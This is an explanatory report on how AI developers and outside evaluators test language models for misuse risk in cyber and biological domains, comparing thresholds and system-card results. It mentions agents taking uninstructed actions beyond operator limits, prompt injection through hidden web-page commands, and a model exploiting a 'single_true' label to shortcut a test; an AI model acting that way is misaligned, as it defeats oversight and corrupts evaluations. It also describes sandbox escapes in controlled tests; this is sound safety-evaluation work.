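# Testing language models for misuse before release, and what independent evaluators add

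## Who tests a model for misuse, and the two questions they ask

Misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model could help a person do deliberate, serious harm, and whether its safeguards would prevent that. The models tested are mostly large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code on request and can now also operate other software. Developers test their models before release, and outside organisations also test some of them. Most of the effort goes into testing for two kinds of harm, attacks on computer systems and biological or chemical weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the safety policies that twelve leading developers had published by April 2026, and notes that nearly all such policies commit the company to extra protections if a model becomes dangerous enough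 in either field.

### Misuse, accidents and uninstructed action

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose of a drug, that is an accident, and a more accurate model would have avoided it. But greater accuracy makes misuse worse, because a poisoner also needs accurate information about doses.

Harm can also come from a model that acts outside its instructions. Many models now run as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human supervision. In October 2026 three US agencies published guidance on what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach the limits its operator has set. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any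 adversary directed it. So when a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. This case is closer to misuse because a person directed the harm.

The line between misuse and a model acting on its own is less clear in testing than in definition. A model that can break into a company's network could do so for a thief or unasked, so one test of that skill informs both worries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. The protections against the two risks differ much more than the skills do. Refusing a malicious customer does not contain an agent that has strayed from its task. To contain one, an operator needs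 restricted network access and a way to shut the agent down. The UK government's AI Security Institute accordingly lists cyber misuse and safeguards as research areas separate from "control" and "autonomy".

### Could it help, and would it?

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when its safeguards are removed or discounted. A safeguard evaluation tests how well those safeguards hold against someone trying to get round them. Safeguards are anything that stops or limits harmful use, including the refusals a model learns in training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, account checks and bans.

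A test of a model's safeguards cannot replace a test of its capability. Suppose a stranger asks a model to find an unknown flaw in the software of a hospital's drug pumps and to write a program that uses the flaw to stop them. If the model refuses, that is weak evidence about its safeguards, since it covers one wording, from one account, on one version of the model. The refusal is no evidence about capability, because if the model had complied, it might have written a working program or several pages that sounded confident but were useless.

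A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so testers give an equivalent task, on a practice device in a laboratory, to a version of the model that does not refuse. If that version fails after a serious effort to help it succeed, a broken safeguard would do little harm. If it succeeds, the hospital's safety depends on the refusals, filters and monitors, so someone should try to break those too. Agreement is just as ambiguous as refusal, because a model that agrees to help the stranger may still give him no useful help.

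Confusing the two questions leads to wrong scores as well as wrong conclusions. An evaluator who counts every refusal as a failed attempt has measured the model's safeguards but recorded the result as a lack of ability. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report whether refusals affected a capability score, and in how many samples. It also separates both kinds of test from comparisons between models. A comparison requires the same conditions for every model, and those may not be the conditions under which any one of them performs best.

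"Could it help?" is a comparative question, because the person using the model also has search engines, textbooks and perhaps a knowledgeable friend. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with only the other means available. A model can answer many chemistry questions correctly and still give a trained chemist almost no uplift.

DualChem, a recent chemistry test, produced results on both questions. Scale AI, a private company, built it with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 questions whose answers could help a legitimate chemist or a malicious one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. These scores are only a partial measure of capability, since accuracy on questions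 is not the same as uplift. The researchers also found that when models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it in most cases. This finding concerns safeguards, which accuracy scores don't measure. It does not prove that the models were wrong to answer, because the answers to many of the questions have ordinary uses.

Developers usually test a model's capability first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI companies, describes a two-stage process. The developer first checks whether the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability defined in advance. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This order saves work on weak models, but a developer that underestimates a model's capability may skip the safeguard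 stage altogether.

Evaluators need to test what even a well-guarded model can do, because its safeguards can be removed. The clearest example is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its numerical parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Zhang points out that anyone with the weights can disable the filters and train away the refusals without being seen. For such a model, "could it?" is therefore a far more important question than "would it?".

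### The testers

The developer's own teams run both stages, and they know the most about the model and how it was trained. Specialist firms test for particular dangers for a fee. For example, the security company Irregular has published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. Non-profits such as METR design their own tests and use them on several companies' models. Government institutes test for threats to national security and public safety, and report their findings to ministers and officials. Auditors examine the developer's evidence and reasoning, and may never run the model.

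Everyone on that list except the developer is a third-party evaluator. The labels overlap, and whether evaluators are paid doesn't always show which label applies. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

Two government institutes are prominent in this field. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and leading developers give it access to models before release. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is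 the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

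The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons for a company with its own testers to invite others in: outsiders can confirm that the company's tests were sound, study the same question by a different method, or supply expertise the company lacks. The work outsiders do depends on the reason for inviting them. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user might achieve. Few outside organisations had the computing infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI instead had external assessors review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the retraining process in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. This was a useful audit, but OpenAI was still the only party to have run the experiment.

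### From training to release, and after

The work starts before the model is finished. Staff set out the threat scenarios that concern them and choose the thresholds. During training, they test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points. Outside evaluators who come in before release generally receive a checkpoint too. Training may continue after they finish, so the public may get a different version from the one they tested.

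For capability tests, the developer may also prepare a helpful-only model, a version trained or adjusted to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI gave one to a panel of biology experts for its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 releases. The experts worked through harmful scenarios they had devised from start to finish, then scored how much the model's guidance would have helped someone like themselves, compared with a novice. Other groups tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks with the safeguards both on and off.

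A model does little without a harness, the software that provides its prompts, tools, memory of earlier steps, and rules for retrying after an error. The harness can determine the result of a test. OpenAI gives the example of a model that may finish a long task when its harness preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions, but never completes the task in a simpler harness.

Building a good harness is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test. A low score can come from poor elicitation or poor ability, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. If a model completes a dangerous task without taking a shortcut, they know it can do the task, but if it fails, a better-equipped attacker might still get it to succeed. Similarly, finding one way to bypass a safeguard proves that the safeguard has a weakness, but searching without finding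 one proves much less. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Safeguard testing tends to come late because testers need safeguards close to those users will face. At release, the developer publishes a system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards, often with summaries of outside evaluators' findings. Some evaluators publish fuller reports of their own, though OpenAI's assessors first submit theirs to the company for review.

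Testing continues after release. Developers monitor use, and some pay rewards to outsiders who find weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the most dangerous ways around a model's safeguards might emerge only after release, when a far more varied set of adversaries tries to get past them. A developer can respond by tightening a filter or closing accounts if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

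Once a model is released, an evaluator also no longer needs the developer's permission to test it. The American centre, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

### A short history

Outside testing of this kind is only a few years old. OpenAI says it began the practice with GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023 after letting external groups test early checkpoints. Much of that work was red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make the model behave harmfully.

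Governments began testing models before release in 2024. That year the American and British institutes, both then named AI Safety Institutes, jointly tested a model before its release. The British institute's first technical report on its evaluations had already covered both capabilities (cyber, chemical, biological and agent) and the effectiveness of safeguards. In June 2026, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the American institute had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. But the American arrangements have not become easier to inspect. By September, the White House had still not published its August testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

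The tests also changed over the same period. Early evaluations mostly consisted of asking the model questions and grading its answers. Evaluators still use such tests, partly because they are easy to repeat. Examples include DualChem and the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. But grading answers reveals little about whether a model could carry out an entire intrusion, from the first scan of a network to the theft of its data. Evaluators now test this by giving an agent tools and a simulated target and letting it attempt the intrusion.

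Grading became harder as a result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the final booking was correct, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. In a cyber test, checking only the outcome can understate or overstate an agent's ability. The agent may complete most of the hard steps of an attack without reaching its target, or reach the target by finding the answer in a file the testers accidentally left accessible.

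## Choosing threat scenarios and setting thresholds

A developer needs a threat model before it can choose its tests. A threat model describes who might use the AI model to do harm, what resources they have, and the steps they would take to cause it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how companies build one. They typically begin with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and draw on past attacks, surveys of specialists and workshops. They then write scenarios, each with an attacker, a method, a sequence of steps and an estimate of the damage. Within each scenario they look for bottlenecks, the steps attackers find hardest today, because an AI model that helps with these adds more danger than one that helps with steps attackers can already manage.

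### From an attacker to a test

Suppose a gang of five wants to hold a chain of hospitals to ransom. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, a widely used description of an intrusion, has seven stages: reconnaissance, preparing a weapon, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing malicious software, taking remote control, and acting on the goal. The gang can already write convincing emails and rent malicious software, but the hospitals keep their systems up to date, and nobody in the gang can find a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. The developer would therefore learn much more about the threat from this gang by testing whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in current software than by testing whether it writes good phishing emails.

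A state intelligence service already employs people who find software flaws, so a developer worried about that attacker might measure how much time or money the model saves, but few developers do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers, although highly skilled and well-funded groups may be able to do the most harm.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details affect how testers run a test. For example, testers often let a model attempt a task many times and count a success if any attempt works, and the attacker's budget and patience determine whether five attempts or a hundred is realistic. Yet most of the twelve company policies that Zhang compared are vague about these attributes. The AI company Magic was an exception, specifying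 a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explanation, and several described no attacker at all.

Developers also have to decide which harms deserve this work. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The model must have a plausible path to causing the harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Attackers must not have been able to cause it with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Misuse such as a fraud that ruins a few hundred families falls far below the severity threshold, and OpenAI deals with it by other means.

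### Novices, experts and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this reasoning to the company's most capable released model. One of the two kinds of biological attacker OpenAI considers is a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory work is a main obstacle for this person, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and seldom write down, and troubleshooting failed experiments. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about faulty or difficult laboratory procedures.

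The other attacker is an expert who already has those skills but lacks a design for a new and highly dangerous agent. OpenAI named creative ideas and the design of novel pathogens as important bottlenecks for this attacker. Its tests use less dangerous stand-ins for that work. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. In others, it ranks how readily certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, or forecasts which mutations will appear as a bacteria-infecting virus evolves.

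These tasks are narrower than designing a pathogen, and OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly on them probably has limited ability at the harder task. That inference holds only if the harder task depends on the same skills. After a workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, OpenAI listed five bottlenecks for this level: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. All four tests it used to judge Astra at this level measure novel design, so low scores are little evidence of how much the model could help an expert produce a design they already have.

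OpenAI wrote three scenarios for catastrophic cyberattacks: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. Unlike many developers, it considers well-resourced attackers as well as small groups.

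### The thresholds of three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all turn their threat models into capability thresholds, but they divide the scale differently. OpenAI has two levels, High for abilities that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical for those that could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic's 2026 system cards use the labels CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, so its "critical" does not correspond to OpenAI's.

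The table compares the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The descriptions of the attackers in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds come from the policies that Zhang surveyed in April 2026. The wording of Google DeepMind's task comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model can help with |
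|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "novice" with "a basic relevant technical background" | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Developing "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the whole production cycle alone |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Known weapons |
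| Anthropic, CB-2 | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 describe almost the same kind of person. The upper levels differ more, because Anthropic's example is a team with some resources, while OpenAI refers to a single expert. OpenAI's upper level also covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, can make a regulated or novel agent without human help. A model could reach one company's upper level and not the other's.

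The companies also use different baselines for comparison. OpenAI measures how much its models help novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed as rival models improve. Google DeepMind compares its models with whatever is "widely available", which changes over time. Stelling and colleagues warn that when the baseline moves like this, one company's weaker safeguards can become the standard for the rest.

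In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Equipped with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
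- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies "only a high level desired goal".

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. A hardened system has extra protections against attack. Either condition is enough to reach Critical, so a model that builds such exploits qualifies even if it has never carried out an intrusion from start to finish.

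Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is much less specific. It requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", and names no task or target. Anthropic's threshold in January 2026, before the company rewrote its policy, was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody has settled how much help is "significant", so each company must judge for itself. OpenAI's definitions also require judgement, because two companies could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the targets were "hardened" or numerous enough to count as "many".

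### Turning a threshold into a score

OpenAI defines its High threshold in a sentence about novices and weapons, not as a test score. It therefore gives each biology test an "indicative threshold", a score that it takes as a sign that the model may have reached the High threshold.

For three of the four laboratory tests, OpenAI set this score at the 80th percentile of human experts, so about four in five experts scored lower. On the virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%. Their 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% as an estimate of the 80th. This method bases the threshold on scores people have achieved, but the groups of experts can be small. For one test OpenAI recruited 12 scientists with doctorates, so the threshold of 36.4% depends roughly on the scores of the third- and fourth-best.

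The remaining laboratory test has 60 multiple-choice questions, and its threshold is an expert consensus score of 80%. OpenAI got this score by marking the experts' most common answer to each question. A consensus is usually harder to beat than a typical expert, since one person's mistake has no effect if the others choose correctly. So the choice between a consensus and a percentile can change how high the threshold is, even with the same experts and questions.

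For each of the three newest design tests, OpenAI writes that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult." It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The threshold for the protein test is an average R² of 0.60. R² measures how much of the variation in the real results a model's predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. The threshold for the coronavirus test is 0.75 on a composite score. For the evolution test, it is 9.40 on an error scale where lower is better, and OpenAI also consulted a baseline calculated from earlier mutations.

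No known change in danger occurs at the 0.60 threshold. The 80th percentile is at least based on how well experts performed, whereas 0.60 is based on what only 14 experts thought would be worrying. A different 14 might have chosen 0.50 or 0.70, and OpenAI says it expects to change the thresholds as it learns more.

Astra missed all three of these thresholds by a wide margin, so slightly lower thresholds would not have changed the result. It came much closer on the fourth design test, about the protein shells of viruses used to deliver genes, where it scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. If OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.500, both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have crossed it.

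A developer must then combine the test results. OpenAI treated Astra as High after it passed three of four laboratory thresholds, and as below Critical after it passed none of the four design thresholds. A model that passed one or two design thresholds would have been harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in cybersecurity, too, it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

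### Can developers set their own thresholds?

Developers write these thresholds, decide whether their models have reached them, and can revise them, and they have a commercial interest in releasing the models. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI assessed twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. They argue that words such as "severe" and "acceptable" give outsiders no condition to check.

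Google DeepMind has made the thresholds in its policy vaguer. Version 2.0 had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and version 3.0 replaced them with one general definition. The company also removed references to particular kinds of help and weapon from its chemical and biological threshold. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, though they allow that the company's internal practice may have stayed the same or improved. Outsiders still cannot tell whether a model that would have crossed the old threshold would cross the new one.

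OpenAI has loosened its rules as well. It had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it abolished the "low" and "medium" levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the new rules also allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the changes, and some praised OpenAI for publishing them.

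But a revision can also correct a bad test. OpenAI replaced two of its biological design tests around the time of Astra's release. In one of the old tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI says it had begun work on replacements before it tested Astra. It also published Astra's scores on the old tests, which were below the old thresholds, so the change did not keep the model out of a higher classification.

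Developers can answer the wider objection by saying that they classify a model at the higher level as a precaution when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI did this with Astra's biological abilities. Astra refused many of the 60 multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer because the model might have been able to answer the question. This raised the score from 63% to 90%, past the threshold of 80%. Without that rule, Astra would have passed two of the four laboratory thresholds rather than three. OpenAI classified Astra as High but acknowledged that later laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

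Precaution had a larger effect in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It imposed extra monitoring on the model before it had a firm answer. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The evidence also allowed a more lenient reading, because the security firm Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI gave weight to its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two systems did not satisfy the threshold's requirement of "many".

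OpenAI was cautious in classifying Astra, but it kept discretion over what the classification required. Its framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. After finding in August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company also announced that it would "evolve" the framework itself.

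Precaution also becomes less useful if tests can no longer clear any new model. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, already publicly available, could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. According to Zhang, the company warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". A company that always assumes the worst would then have to put every new model in the higher category, unless it made exceptions based on its own judgement of which models are safe enough, which would again leave the decision to the company.

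## Measuring what the model could add to an attack

Capability tests range from lists of questions that software can mark to two-month laboratory trials with volunteers. The time and labour a test takes affect which versions of a model are tested. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported running automated biology tests on several checkpoints, but the slower work with experts and volunteers on only one, from earlier in training. It then used the automated scores to argue that this checkpoint had dangerous abilities comparable to those of the finished model. An automated test can therefore matter even when a better test exists, because it may be the only link between the version people studied and the one customers use.

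### Questions with known answers

The cheapest tests are question sets, such as the four on laboratory work that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra. The largest of the four is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Even with four statements there are 16 possible answers, so guessing rarely works.

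Two of the other sets require short written answers. In ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the model is given a common published procedure with a serious error inserted and a description of the failed result, and must explain how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work. Scientists who had adapted a procedure from a publication had to change several steps so that the model could not find the answer online. OpenAI built the last set, which covers tacit knowledge, with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific.

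| Test | Questions | Experts | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322, choose all true statements | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answer | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, four choices each | Expert consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
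| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct, so OpenAI classified it as High as a precaution. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, are saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and it may retire both. Without them, the only evidence from questions would be a clear pass in virology and a clear failure on ProtocolQA.

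That failure reflects the experts' scores as much as Astra's. The model's unadjusted scores on the two short-answer tests are only seven points apart, but the thresholds are nearly 18 points apart because the experts did much better on ProtocolQA. Whether a model scores above or below "expert level" therefore depends on how hard the experts found that set of questions.

Question sets are most useful for spotting weak models. A model that cannot explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to be much help to a novice facing that problem. A high score is harder to interpret, because experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the details needed to answer them. A novice may not know which details matter, and may not notice when the model's answer is wrong.

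### When the model refuses

Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, most of all on the tacit-knowledge set. Its two percentages there correspond to 38 right answers out of 60 and 16 refusals. OpenAI also counts as a refusal any "safe completion", meaning a reply that leaves out the dangerous part of the answer.

If an evaluator marks refusals as wrong, Astra scores 38 out of 60, or 63.3%. This is how often someone who simply asked the questions would have got the right answer from the version tested. It does not show that Astra knows less than the experts, because nobody knows how it would have answered the 16 questions it refused.

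OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives Astra 54 out of 60, or 90%. This is an upper bound, so Astra may know fewer than 90% of the answers. The score still supports a precautionary classification, which requires only that OpenAI cannot rule out expert-level knowledge. It is a poor way to compare models, though, because a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the very large rises in some of its reported scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside commentary, also treats the few large rises as likely artefacts of the adjustment.

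Astra correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it did not refuse, or 86%. SecureBio also excludes refusals when it calculates accuracy in its own tests of the model. The 86% figure applies to all 60 questions only if the 16 that Astra refused were about as hard for it as the rest. They may not have been, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests does not refuse at random.

The 80% threshold requires 48 right answers, so Astra would have needed 10 more from the 16 questions it refused. At its 86% accuracy on the other questions, it would have got about 14 of them right and passed. If it had known none of the answers and guessed among the four choices, it would have got about four right and failed with 70%. It seems more likely that Astra would have passed than failed, but the score alone can't confirm this.

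Testing a helpful-only model is a more direct way to check whether refusals explain low scores, because it answers the questions. OpenAI used one for the biological design tests behind its Critical threshold, which cover work it trained its released models to refuse. Removing the refusals made little difference. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 on the protein test, against 0.40 for the ordinary version. On the coronavirus test it scored 0.45 against 0.42, and on the evolution test, where lower is better, 12.58 against 13.13. The helpful-only version was still far from all three thresholds, so refusals do not explain why Astra fell short.

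A helpful-only model is a separate version with its own training, so it may be slightly worse at some tasks for reasons unrelated to refusals. Its score may also differ by chance. On the protein test, OpenAI took the better of the two scores.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran each automated biology test on several checkpoints and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score. This estimates the upper limit of the model's ability without crediting it for answers it never gave. But the highest scores on different tests may come from different versions, so there may be no single version as capable as the full set of results suggests. Taking the highest of several scores also favours lucky runs.

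Anthropic's practice has since become more complicated because it now sells one model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains that the two have identical weights. Fable is for the public and has extra protections in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for approved customers and has looser ones. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the model can do, and Fable to learn what the public will experience. But Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so a low score could reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic therefore also keeps a helpful-only version.

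### Tasks for agents

In the design tests, unlike the question sets, the model works as an agent with data, software and time to try things out, and the evaluators compare its predictions with measurements from real experiments. In a test on gene-delivery viruses from the company Dyno Therapeutics, Astra received 5,000 variants of a protein shell, with laboratory results for each, and had to predict how well another 1,100 variants would assemble. It could write and run code and search the web.

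OpenAI scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means the model put the variants in exactly the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one. A simple method based on ESM-2, a protein model that anyone can download, scored 0.288, and Astra scored 0.528. This comparison comes closer to measuring uplift than an accuracy score does, because it shows how much Astra improves on a tool an attacker could already use. Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

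One test that OpenAI has now retired compared the model with existing tools even more directly. Astra had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to certain proteins, and its designs beat those of Ledidi, a free design program, 11% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. However, another AI model judged the designs, and nobody checked whether they would actually bind. OpenAI worried that a strong model might learn to repeat the judge's mistakes, which would look like skill. Its three new tests therefore all use unpublished laboratory data, which the model also cannot look up.

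Anthropic compares its models with people instead. In its test of designing biological sequences and predicting what they do, Mythos Preview was the first model to come close to leading experts at both. The two companies set different tasks and used different standards, so this result is not necessarily stronger than Astra's. OpenAI's thresholds for its newest tests are not based on human scores, so a model could match the best human scientists and still fall below the thresholds. Anthropic's September card lists a test of gene-delivery viruses under the same name as OpenAI's, which may eventually make such comparisons easier.

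Agent tasks are also the usual way to test hacking skills. OpenAI has dropped two older sets of tasks that its models had saturated and now uses several harder ones. In one, Sandbox Bench, the model attacks 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses to contain or filter what its own systems do. The software's maintainers knew of only one of the flaws. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

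A success of this kind shows that the model can do the work, not just describe it. But the evaluators have already chosen the target, gathered the materials and decided what counts as success. An attacker has to do those things too, and a model that can complete a task might still be bad at choosing which task to attempt. Anthropic's biology experts noticed this kind of weakness in Mythos Preview, which struggled to tell valuable ideas from implausible ones.

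### Trials under expert supervision

Researchers who use AI to look for software flaws normally steer it toward parts of the program they know well, suggest ideas and stop it from pursuing dead ends. OpenAI forbade this when it tested Astra against a web browser and the kernel of an operating system, the core that controls everything else. OpenAI's experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not give it knowledge or influence the direction of its research.

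Both targets were widely used and hardened. Astra received a goal, the software's source code, working copies to attack and a few common research tools. It could use the web and divide the work among up to 64 subagents.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious code from web pages. This took 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the public release's security protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the kernel test, which took less than 12 hours in total, Astra built an attack that let a user with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it.

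Experts were needed to catch the missing protections. An automated marker that checked only whether the attack worked would have recorded a misleading success against a hardened browser after 29 hours. Astra then broke the official release in another 12 hours, but it started from a working attack on the weaker copy. The fairer figure for the official release is therefore 41 hours, plus one instruction from a person.

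These are the strongest demonstrations in OpenAI's cyber tests, since they used real products and allowed no expert guidance. But a single success doesn't establish how often Astra would succeed, and OpenAI reports neither a success rate nor the computing cost. It has also withheld the products' names while their makers repair the flaws, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The tests didn't measure uplift either. No group of human researchers attempted the same targets without Astra, so the results don't show how much time it would save a skilled attacker. The saving would be much larger for an attacker who could never have found the flaws without it.

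In biology, experts usually judge a model's advice, because testers can't let it carry out an attack. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to work through the development of a weapon with Mythos Preview, from the first idea to its use, and to rate how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 meant that it offered insights few people in the world could. Anthropic had decided in advance that a median of 2 would suggest the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. For CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give the model a 4.

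The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. The experts valued how quickly the model combined research from different fields, which could reduce weeks of reading to one session. They also found that it preferred complicated methods to simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as facts, and rarely challenged a user's mistaken assumptions.

Expert ratings can cover a whole weapons project, which no set of questions does. They are still opinions from a small group, and only two experts assessed chemical weapons. Several biologists agreed that the model helped most in areas they knew least about. One warned that this could be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

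### Trials with people

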